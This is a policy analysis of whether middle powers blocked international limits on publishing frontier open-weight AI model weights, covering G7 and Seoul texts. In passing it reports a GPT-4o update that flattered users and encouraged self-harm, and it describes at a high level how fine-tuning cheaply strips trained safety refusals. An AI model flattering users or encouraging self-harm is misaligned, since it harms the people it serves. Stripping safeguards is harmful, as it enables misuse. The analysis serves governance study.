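# Middle powers, open-weight AI and international rules on releasing frontier models

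## Open weights, middle powers and what counts as blocking a rule

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, or its "learned numerical parameters" in the definition that G7 ministers adopted in 2026. Anyone who has the weights and a large enough computer can run the model and modify it. Companies such as Anthropic keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the company's servers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data was also released. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. People often call such models "open source", a looser term that the G7 ministers have tried to make more precise with a graded typology.

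Many governments outside the United States and China favour open-weight models, including those of France, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some researchers want limits on publishing the most dangerous frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time). The international texts of 2023 to 2026 contain a good deal about testing frontier models but very little about when a developer may publish one. The governments that favour open weights may have kept such limits out, but showing that they did would take more evidence than this. The answer bears on whether a future coalition could restrain the release of dangerous weights without those governments.

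### What publishing weights does

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but this does not remove copies people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, still counts such deletion as a significant barrier to casual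 misuse.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Some are filters outside the model that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and a little further training (fine-tuning) removes them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Keeping harmful material out of the training data can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues still expect enough fine-tuning to undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal laborious.

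The same freedom makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' records on site. A university can adapt it to a language that no large company serves well. Researchers who could never afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model can examine one in detail, as independent safety researchers did with DeepSeek's R1.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) weighs these effects model by model: publishing some models might enable acute misuse even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power. That reasoning suggests a limit that applies only above a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or state promises to act. The threshold is hard to set. One approach is to judge each release by how much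 it adds to the risk from models already in circulation, but many small increases can add up to a large one.

### Release provisions and their neighbours

A release provision is a clause that sets conditions on, delays or forbids making a model's weights public. Several other duties resemble it. Here is one invented clause of each kind:

- Release: "A developer shall not publish the weights of a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon."
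- Testing: "Before putting a model into service, a developer shall test whether it gives such help."
- Reporting: "A developer shall make the results of these tests public within thirty days."
- Security: "A developer shall store unreleased weights where only named staff can reach them."

A developer could comply fully with the testing, reporting and security clauses, discover that its model helps untrained people make biological weapons, disclose this publicly, and then publish the weights. Only the release clause would prevent this. The security clause is the easiest to misread because it mentions weights and is meant to keep them from getting out, but it covers theft and staff carelessness, while the release clause restricts the developer's own decision to publish.

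The related duties all have real counterparts. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to test before deployment, publish transparency reports and limit access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies used the same phrase in their 2024 Seoul pledges, reproduced in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

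Some clauses are harder to classify. A promise not to deploy any model above some level of danger doesn't mention weights, but it restricts their publication if posting them counts as deployment. Compulsory staged release, which requires a developer to give a model to progressively larger groups before releasing it to everyone, meets the definition because it delays publication. An exemption that spares open-weight developers some paperwork does not, because it doesn't make publication harder for anyone. A dispute over such an exemption can still produce a useful record of what each government wanted.

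### Which states, and why they like open weights

A middle power here is a state that has diplomatic weight and some AI capacity but is far behind the United States and China in frontier AI. The five states named above are the main cases, and Britain, Canada, Germany and Brazil also fit. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that none of them can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own.

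The middle powers are not a bloc. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that India has the most projects, eleven, and that only a handful of places, such as India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of computing, models and data. Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), writing for the British think tank Chatham House, describe four different strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool resources with other states, or hedge among suppliers. A government aligned with Washington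 has a reason, which a hedging government lacks, to follow Washington's policy on open weights.

The middle powers also don't all belong to the same international groups. *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Crouse, 2023) lists the G7 as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, together with the European Union. India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were not part of the group.

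Open weights appeal to governments partly because they save money. A government can fine-tune an existing model on local text to handle its own language and customs, at what CNAS calls a "fraction of the cost" of building a new one. Open weights also offer independence, because a downloaded model keeps running whatever a foreign supplier decides, whereas relying on a single supplier "lets one government switch off national capability overnight", according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*. Chatham House judges foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but still considers them a form of dependence.

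Practice matches the stated preference. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift piece by a co-author of the CNAS index, counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China as of January 2026. Of these, 37 had released weights in some form, 11 of them with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use. Another six had announced that they would release weights. Only three, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, were clearly closed.

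That is good evidence that these governments favor openness, but much weaker evidence that they would fight a release provision, because one with a high threshold would hardly affect the models they build. By CNAS's count, about two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The provision would hurt the projects that adapt other developers' models. Of the 25 national projects in the index that name the model they started from, 14 used Llama. If a rule stopped Meta or Alibaba from publishing strong new models, such projects would have to adapt older ones. A middle power could therefore have a real motive to object to limits on models it did not make, but this doesn't show that any of them did object.

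### What a claim of blocking has to show

To block a clause is to prevent its adoption. To dilute it is to weaken it, for example by making it optional, narrower or vaguer. A claim that a state did either to a release provision needs four things:

1. A proposal. Somebody put such a clause forward, in a draft, an amendment or a negotiating paper.
2. An objection. That state opposed the clause, on the record or in a reliable account of the talks.
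3. A change. The text that followed dropped the clause or weakened it.
4. A counterfactual. There is reason to think that the clause would have passed if the state had not objected.

Suppose the first draft of a summit declaration contains the words "developers will withhold weights above agreed thresholds". Japan, for example, sends a note objecting to it, and in the next draft developers will only "consider the risks of open release". If every other delegation had accepted the first wording, Japan clearly diluted the clause. But if the United States also sent an objection that week, the claim about Japan fails the counterfactual test, even though there was still a proposal, an objection and a change, because the clause would probably have been weakened without Japan.

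Many international forums work by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. This makes blocking easy, since one firm refusal is enough. It also makes blocking hard to see, because drafters who expect a state to refuse may leave a clause out before it has to object. The test misses this kind of influence unless a negotiator later describes it. A failed test therefore means only that nobody has documented any influence, though there may have been some.

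Documents that could settle such questions sometimes become available. The Council of the EU has on file a revised draft of the declaration for the 2026 summit in New Delhi, with the letters A, B and C as placeholders for the endorsing countries. A reader can compare a draft like this with the final text to see what changed, but also needs the delegations' comments to learn who asked for a change.

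### Other reasons why a clause might be missing

The simplest explanation for the lack of a rule limiting open-weight releases is that nobody proposed one, which is quite different from a country defeating one. Risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated", according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), although thresholds in general are often stated as a priority in international AI governance. A delegate who wanted a release provision therefore had no agreed test to put in it. Middle powers were also unlikely to supply one. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds much worry about dependence in their debates about AI sovereignty, and little about shared catastrophic risks.

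The United States or China may not have wanted a clause restricting open weights. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify such restrictions, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor open weights and act later. A clause that the United States thought premature was unlikely to be adopted in any forum that needed its agreement. The agency reported after the G7 had issued the Hiroshima code, so this is direct evidence only about later texts. The evidence about China is more circumstantial. Chinese companies are major suppliers of open-weight models, and when China chaired a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in July 2026, the ministers encouraged support for open-source models with "strong security assurance" (APEC 2026). But the other ministers agreed to that paragraph too, so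 it does not reflect China's view alone.

Developers may have resisted rules on releasing model weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models. But companies that keep their own best models closed can still oppose restrictions on open weights. Nearly 150 companies signed a letter against new restrictions on open-weight models, including OpenAI and Google, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive also rejects a ban.

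Finally, the forum may have been too voluntary and general for any such clause. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. If so, the lack of one on weights needs no separate explanation.

These explanations can be true together, and a final text that is silent on release does not help to choose among them. Write $B$ for "a middle power blocked a release provision" and $N$ for "nobody proposed one". By Bayes' rule,

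$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{silence})}{P(N \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid B)}{P(\text{silence} \mid N)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(N)}.$$

Silence is almost certain under both stories, so the first fraction on the right is about 1, and reading the text should not change a reader's odds. The same is true if $N$ is replaced with American, Chinese or corporate opposition. Praise for openness is only slightly more informative, because it shows what the signatories were willing to endorse but not whether anyone asked them for a limit.

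### The instruments, 2023 to 2026

Of the texts in the table, only the EU AI Act is law. The numbers of signatory states for the Seoul summit of May 2024 come from the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the number of companies comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The count for New Delhi rose after the event, from 88 countries and international organisations in Fortune (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The date of the G7's statement on openness comes from the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped prepare the statement.

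| Date | Instrument | Who signed or adopted it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | The G7, as guidance for developers | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first; others joined later | No |
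| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | No |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU | Yes |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Dozens of governments, without the United States or Britain | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations on the later count, including the United States and China | No |
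| 29 May 2026 | G7 vision on AI openness | G7 digital and technology ministers | No |
| 23 July 2026 | APEC Chengdu Statement | Ministers of the Asia-Pacific economies, with China in the chair | No |

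## The G7: the Hiroshima code and the 2026 statement on openness

The G7 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or voting rules. One member holds the presidency each year, and its officials normally prepare the drafts and run the meetings. All seven states and the European Union issue the final text jointly, so in practice each has to accept it. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The United States takes over in 2027.

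Two G7 texts bear most directly on open-weight models. Leaders issued the Hiroshima code of conduct under Japan's presidency, and digital ministers adopted a "Vision on AI openness" under France's. Both countries favour open weights, and both prepared drafts as president. A government that prepares the draft can leave out a clause it dislikes and see whether anyone asks for it, instead of having to object. Only members could have blocked anything, and India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had no seat.

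The EU helped Japan shape the Hiroshima code almost from the start, and the United States at least knew of the EU's plans. G7 leaders launched the process at their summit on 19 May 2023. Twelve days later, according to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, the Commission told a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council that it would work on a code of conduct. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does research for the G7, surveyed G7 members over the summer. Digital ministers endorsed a provisional list of ten principles on 7 September, and leaders issued the finished code on 30 October.

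The code is also weak, which matters when guessing at motives. It offers "voluntary guidance" to developers and does not require governments to enforce it. A government worried about its open-weight developers had less to fear from a clause in the code than from one in a statute, though voluntary codes sometimes become law.

### The code, action by action

The G7 code lists eleven actions for developers. A limit on release would have fitted most easily into Action 1 (assessing risks), Action 2 (monitoring after deployment) or Action 6 (security).

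Under Action 1, developers should test their systems at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". They should look for risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The results should "inform action to address the identified AI risks", so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The code does not state that a developer should withhold a model's weights if its safeguards would not survive publication. A developer that cannot bring a risk down to a reasonable level should presumably hold the system back, but Action 1 does not state this, define an unreasonable risk or specify who should judge one.

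Under Action 2, developers should "monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after deployment" and act on what they find. This is hard to read as a limit on release, because the duty applies only "as and when appropriate" and the suggested methods, such as prizes for people who report flaws, work just as well for published weights. A strict reading would be hard for an open-weight developer to satisfy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and correct it, but a company that has published the weights cannot see what happens on other people's machines. On that reading, one could argue that an open-weight developer should not publish a risky model at all.

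Only Action 6 mentions weights. Under it, developers should store them securely to "reduce both the risk of unsanctioned release and the risk of unauthorized access". A release is unsanctioned when the developer has not approved it, so Action 6 does not apply if the company's management decides to post the weights. The passage on insider threats also excludes deliberate publication, since it concerns "proprietary and unreleased" weights. American companies had already used that phrase in their July 2023 promises to the White House, and Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on those promises. The wording that excludes deliberate publication therefore seems to have come from the US government and the companies it was dealing with, rather than from the Japanese or French governments.

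Action 3, on transparency, comes closer to addressing the decision to publish. It says developers should issue a report for "all new significant releases", including the results of tests of a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This implies that someone at the company must decide whether the system is fit. The G7 asks for the evidence behind that decision but sets no standard for making it.

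The code comes closest to a prohibition in its preamble, which says organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems in ways that, among other things, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and security. If posting weights online counts as deployment, this sentence covers the release of a model that would help terrorists build a weapon. It would equally cover selling access to the same model through a website. But the code does not define deployment, and it gives no capability threshold, test or procedure for applying the sentence, so a developer who thinks a release poses modest risks can publish and still claim to follow the code.

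None of the eleven actions restricts a developer's own decision to publish weights. The code also doesn't praise open models or exempt them. When one government wants to limit open release and another wants to protect it, they usually compromise on a sentence that acknowledges both benefits and risks. The code has no such sentence, which is weak evidence that the governments never seriously negotiated over the subject.

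The preamble also says, "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". Canada, for example, could pass a law against publishing the weights of models that help with biological weapons and present it as its way of carrying out Action 1, while France could leave the choice to developers. No member can cite the code as a reason why another must loosen or tighten its policy on open weights. The ministers' version of September 2023 gave examples of these approaches, ranging "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments", so the ministers clearly had binding law in mind as one option. Given this flexibility, a government that disliked a release provision could have accepted it and then not applied it.

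### The search for a proposal

No proposal on open models from the Hiroshima talks is publicly known, whether by a middle power or anyone else. The public record of the talks is limited, so this is only weak evidence that nobody made one.

The best available evidence about drafting is the provisional list in the statement by G7 (2023) ministers. Comparing it with the final code shows what changed in the last seven weeks:

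- In September, developers were to "take appropriate safety measures" before deployment. In October, they were to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout the system's life.
- The September text had developers "endeavor to" find and fix vulnerabilities after deployment. The final text dropped "endeavor to" and added incidents and patterns of misuse.
- The security principle gained physical security, and developers were now to "invest in and implement" controls rather than only invest in them.
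- The final code has an eleventh action, on training data, personal data and intellectual property.

The revisions generally made the text longer and somewhat stricter. The September list has no release provision, so none was dropped by October, and the comparison shows no sign that the text was weakened. It can't rule out an earlier draft with such a clause, or an oral proposal that a delegation later withdrew.

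The idea of restricting release was being discussed when the Hiroshima process began in May 2023. That month, the OECD held an expert meeting on generative AI. The summary (OECD, 2023) includes the suggestion that governments could combine "controlled model releases" with rules for the applications that people build on the models. It also notes that powerful models were already circulating through deliberate releases, open-source work and leaks, which was a reason to think that controlling releases was already too late.

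The G7 governments' stated worries were mostly about things other than publishing dangerous model weights. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents G7 members' answers to a questionnaire meant to help guide the talks. The ministers' September summary of the report lists transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety among the main concerns. In testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, gave a parliamentary committee a similar ranking, with disinformation first, then copyright, then privacy, and bias also on the list. Publishing dangerous weights would have come under security and safety, if anywhere. A government could still have raised it in its answers without it appearing in these short lists.

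Outsiders could also propose a limit. In October 2023 the European Commission surveyed interested organisations to guide the process. CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank on regulation, made four recommendations, including adapting the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act to generative AI across the G7 and beyond. The survey replies would be a good place to look for an early release provision, but a think tank's suggestion would meet the first condition for blocking only if a government then objected to it.

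Press reports from the time cover the outcome. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), citing German government circles, says the agreement came while Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, was visiting the United States. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post contrasts the EU, which led on regulating AI, with the "more hands-off approach" of Japan and the United States. This suggests that G7 members divided differently over regulation than over open weights. Japan, like the United States, the group's most powerful member, generally preferred light rules, so it would have been reluctant to propose a release limit even if it had no view on open models.

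### What developers have to report

Leaders had called the code a "living document", so a later presidency could have reopened it, but Italy, Canada and France worked instead on a system for reporting on it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 had the OECD design a questionnaire for developers to describe how they apply the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in the summer of 2024 and a launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and counts 39 questions in seven sections.

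The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mentions weights in one question, in the section on information security, about how a company protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". Other questions cover how developers decide whether a model is fit to leave the development stage and how their public documents reflect new releases. No question covers whether a company publishes weights, how it decides to, or what it does differently when it plans to. A company that publishes the weights of every model could answer the question on secrets by describing how it protects them before publication.

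Meta and the French company Mistral AI, which both publish open-weight models, helped to develop the questionnaire. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists them as members of the task force, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The questionnaire would probably have left out deliberate publication even without their involvement, because the OECD based it on the code's eleven actions, none of which deals with that subject.

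Even a good question on open weights would have had limited effect. By late November 2025, according to Bogen and colleagues, 24 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese and seven American. None was French, so Mistral had not yet submitted one. The secretariat checks that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It may remove an organisation from its public list for acting against its own report, but this is a small penalty and applies only to promises a company chooses to make. For example, a developer could lose its listing if it reported that it would never publish a model above a certain danger level and then did so.

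The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the second version of the questionnaire, came out on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7 ministers met in Paris. It covers dangerous capabilities in more detail than the first version. Developers can tick a box to report that they have capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks or dangerous autonomy, with extra safeguards once a model reaches them. Another question covers who decides whether to deploy a model, on what evidence, and with what safeguards, such as "phased release". A company could use its answer to describe a policy of withholding weights, but the form still has no question specifically about open weights.

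More than 50 organisations, including Mistral, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, had pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Meta, Google and Anthropic are missing from the list, so a company's attitude to open weights does not predict whether it takes part.

The Hiroshima process also has supporters outside the G7. Bogen and colleagues report that its Friends Group has 57 countries and one region, whose governments support the principles of the process. A separate community of 27 international organisations and companies helps these governments apply it. The Friends Group lets states outside the G7 associate themselves with a text that the G7 has already settled. A middle power in the group could press for changes when the G7 next reviews the code, but it joined too late to affect the 2023 wording.

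### Washington had no limit to offer

The United States provides a better-documented explanation for the gap in the Hiroshima code than any middle power does. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on the day the G7 announced the code, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* reported. The order did not restrict the publication of weights, but it directed the commerce secretary to consult industry, academics and civil society about models with "widely available" weights and to report to the president within 270 days on the benefits, risks and possible policies.

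If the American delegation had sought a release provision in the code, it would thus have been asking allies to agree to a limit on which its own government was about to consult, and prejudging the result of that consultation. The United States is therefore unlikely to have proposed a firm limit, and fairly unlikely to have been willing to accept one from someone else.

The order explains less well why the code lacks a softer clause, such as one saying that developers should consider the particular risks of publishing weights before they do so. Such a clause would have been compatible with a consultation meant to examine those risks. The White House had announced something close to it in July 2023, when it said the companies agreed that weights should be released only when intended and when security risks had been considered. The drafters of the code adopted the companies' promise to protect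 unreleased weights but left this point out, for reasons that are unknown.

American policy then moved away from restrictions. The commerce department ended its consultation in July 2024 by advising the government to monitor open weights but "not restrict" their availability for the time being, as quoted in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*. The OECD was testing its reporting questionnaire that summer, so any government that wanted a tougher question on open weights would have been asking for it just as the United States decided to wait.

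President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, endorsed open-weight models, encouraged their development and left developers to decide whether to publish them. In less than two years, federal policy had moved from an open question to a recommendation to wait and then to active support. Throughout that period, Washington had no general limit on publishing weights that it could have brought to the G7.

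This greatly weakens any claim that Japan or France blocked a limit in 2023. Even if a diplomat's memoir revealed that Japan had removed a release provision from the first draft, we would still need some reason to think that the Biden administration would have signed a firm provision in the same week that it ordered a study of the question. A memoir describing the removal of a softer clause, such as one to "consider the risks", would make a stronger case.

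### The 2026 vision on openness

By 2026 the G7 had begun to address open models. France made them a priority of its presidency, and on 29 May digital ministers adopted the "Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, worked on it with the G7 for three months. Its staff helped draft the text and took part in the negotiations online and in Paris. In an accompanying declaration, the ministers thanked two "knowledge partners", the OECD and the Open Source Initiative.

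The main product is a set of four labels, which G7 members are encouraged to use when they describe a model:

| Label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Published | Published | All published | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Published | Published | Published, or described in detail where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
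| Open Weights AI | Published | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Published | Not required | Not required | Restricted, for example to non-commercial use |

All four are open-weight models in the everyday sense. Under this scheme, DeepSeek's R1, which has a permissive licence, would be Open Weights AI, while Meta's Llama, whose licence excludes some users and uses, would be Weights Available AI. The ministers want to discourage "open washing", in which a company calls a model open but withholds much of what the word implies.

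The G7 did not adopt the Open Source Initiative's definition exactly. It lets a developer describe the training data instead of publishing it only where sharing the data is impossible for legal or technical reasons, while the Initiative allows this in a wider range of cases. An advocate of openness therefore had a documented but limited influence on this text. That influence concerned what a developer must disclose to earn a label, not whether it should publish a dangerous model.

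The ministers' argument for openness is mostly economic. They cite an OECD paper, *The Benefits of AI Openness*, and list good value for money, innovation, local value creation, adaptation to particular industries and "strategic digital autonomy". Autonomy is the middle powers' own reason for liking open weights, and here it appears in a text that the United States also approved. According to the Digital Watch summary, *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper finds that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed models at launch, often at a much lower price, and that across 33 countries, more open-source AI activity is associated with higher economic growth.

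The growth figure is a weak basis for policy on frontier releases. The OECD measured how much AI software a country's programmers contribute to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Growth could be the cause of those contributions, since a growing economy may employ more programmers. Even if openness does cause growth, most of the benefit could come from ordinary models that no proposed threshold would cover. A strong case for publishing those models would not help anyone decide whether to publish one that gives real assistance to a bioterrorist.

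The ministers also accept that openness "should be assessed in light of" problems such as "dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks". Dual use means that the same ability can serve civilian and military or criminal ends. The ministers did not explain the reference to supply chains, but it may partly reflect American worries in 2026 about Chinese models.

The Vision says more work "would be needed" to examine the risks of "AI that is not fully open", such as malicious use, security flaws and problems of accountability. Read literally, this leaves out the most open models. A user can strip the safeguards from these models at least as easily as from those in the bottom tier, and the published training code and data may help. The drafters may have meant that partial openness hides problems that outsiders could find if they had the data. That is a reasonable concern about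 accountability, but a poor description of where malicious use comes from. The ministers did not assign the work to anyone or set a date for it.

The wider declaration largely separates misuse from openness. In the section on secure AI, ministers recognise that malicious actors may misuse models for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also announce discussions about making risk assessments easier to compare. Openness comes in the next section, on helping businesses adopt AI, where ministers call it "a cornerstone of technological leadership and innovation". That section mentions "the management of possible risks", but mainly because ambiguity could undermine trust and slow adoption. The ministers do not ask whether the potential for misuse should affect what developers publish openly.

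The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), an earlier primer for policymakers, offered material for a more balanced treatment. It has a chapter on the benefits and risks of publishing weights, followed by a section on weighing the additional benefits and risks of a release as part of a wider assessment. France, a middle power that favours open models, influenced the agenda by choosing to build on the paper about benefits instead. This would count as blocking only if another member had wanted a limit in the text and failed to get it, and none has come forward. Even if France had been neutral, it is hard to see how such a member could have succeeded, because the American administration is now firmly in favour of open models.

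### Labels for licences and limits on danger

The four labels depend on what a developer publishes and on what terms, not on what the model can do. A small French-Breton translation model and a frontier model that can plan a cyberattack on a power grid would both be labelled Open Weights AI if their developers published the same files under the same licence.

The scheme can rank a developer lower for being cautious. Suppose two companies publish equally capable biology models, one under a licence that allows any use and the other under a licence that forbids weapons work. The G7 defines an open-source licence as one that permits use "without restrictions", so the second model would get the least open label, Weights Available AI. The prohibition would not stop a terrorist, so this ranking does little harm to safety. But it gives developers who want a more open label a reason to remove or leave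 out such restrictions.

This vocabulary could make a later limit harder to adopt, most plausibly through the benefits that governments may attach to it. If a ministry gives grants, public contracts or lighter paperwork to anything that qualifies as Open Source AI, developers will organise their business around qualifying. A later rule against publishing the most capable models would take those benefits away from some developers, who would lobby against it. The order of the list, from most to least open, together with the economic case, also encourages officials to treat more openness as better without asking what is being opened.

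These effects are still hypothetical, and the vocabulary does not legally prevent a limit on releasing weights. The Vision is a "non-binding reference", and the ministers adopted it without prejudice to other rules, including those on AI governance and cybersecurity. A drafter could easily use the G7's definition of weights to write a limit in one sentence: "No developer shall publish the weights of a model above capability threshold T, whatever the licence." Openness labels and capability limits can coexist, just as patent offices classify medicines by who may make them while drug regulators classify them by how dangerous they are. But the clause needs an agreed value for T, which better openness labels would not supply.

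However, a drafter should not use the four labels to define what the rule covers. All four require the developer to release the model free of charge, with the code needed to run it. A rule limited to models with these labels would therefore miss a company that posted dangerous weights without that code or charged a dollar for the download. Anyone with modest skills could write the missing code, and one buyer could pass the weights to everyone else. The rule should instead refer to making weights available to the public by any means.

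The labels also have no place for arrangements between public release and full secrecy. If a developer gave the weights of a powerful model only to vetted hospitals and safety researchers, the model would have no label on the G7's scale, which begins at weights available to everyone, and would probably count as closed. Some such arrangement would be the obvious compromise if governments ever restricted public release, because it would preserve part of the benefit of openness for the people with the strongest claim to it. The G7 could easily add a category for vetted access and record a model's level of danger beside its label. The OECD's reporting form already had boxes for capability thresholds when the ministers met, but the ministers did not connect those thresholds to their labels.

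## The Seoul commitments: promises by companies, not states

Governments wrote the Hiroshima code and invited companies to follow it, but at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made their own promises. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May. Four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. No state signed the commitments, and the leaders who met in Seoul only "note" them in their own declaration.

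No government could veto a clause, because the pledge didn't need consensus among states. A government that disliked the draft could lobby the two hosts or urge its own companies to hold out for different wording. South Korea was well placed to do both, because it was a host and had two companies on the list. But the companies probably had more power than any government except the hosts. Each could refuse to sign, and the hosts evidently valued a long and varied list, which Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, called "a world first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

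Governments also have a role after the signing, because each company sets its own risk thresholds with input from the government of the country where it is headquartered, "as appropriate". The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that government has joined. The French government could therefore press Mistral for lenient or strict thresholds, and if France ever joined a treaty on releasing weights, Mistral's thresholds should in principle follow it. Governments have little reason to publicise such advice, so any influence would be hard to trace.

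### A promise that could cover open release

The commitments, as ETO reproduces them, mention model weights twice, both times in connection with security, and neither passage stops a company from publishing its weights. In the opening paragraph, the companies affirm good practices that include protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". In paragraph III, they promise to explain how they will keep risks within their thresholds, for example with "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

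In Paragraph IV, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below their thresholds. The paragraph doesn't mention weights, but it could restrict their publication. Suppose a company sets its threshold at substantial help for an untrained person in making a pathogen, and its new model gives such help. On the company's own servers, a filter blocks the dangerous requests and brings the risk below the threshold, so the company may sell access. But neither the filter nor the model's trained refusals would stop someone who had the weights. If publication counts as deployment, the company has to keep the weights private.

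The signatories did not define "deploy". A wide reading, which includes publishing a model's weights, seems clearly better, though nobody can enforce it. Engineers often use the word for running a model as a service, and the drafters mentioned weights explicitly elsewhere, which favours a narrow reading. But a narrow reading would let a company publish a model that it considered too dangerous to sell access to, which would defeat the purpose of the paragraph. It also fits badly with paragraph I, in which the companies agree to consider "foreseeable use and misuse" and how well their safeguards reduce the risks. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, took the wide view in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, where she described the companies' task as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

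Even so, the promise is loose. Tech Monitor reported that the companies had not agreed on a common definition of the thresholds when they signed. Each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

The promise also covers only frontier models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this definition excludes most of what companies in the middle powers publish, since their models trail the leading American and Chinese ones. Mistral could sign with little effect on its existing products, so the French government had little reason to fight over the wording on its behalf.

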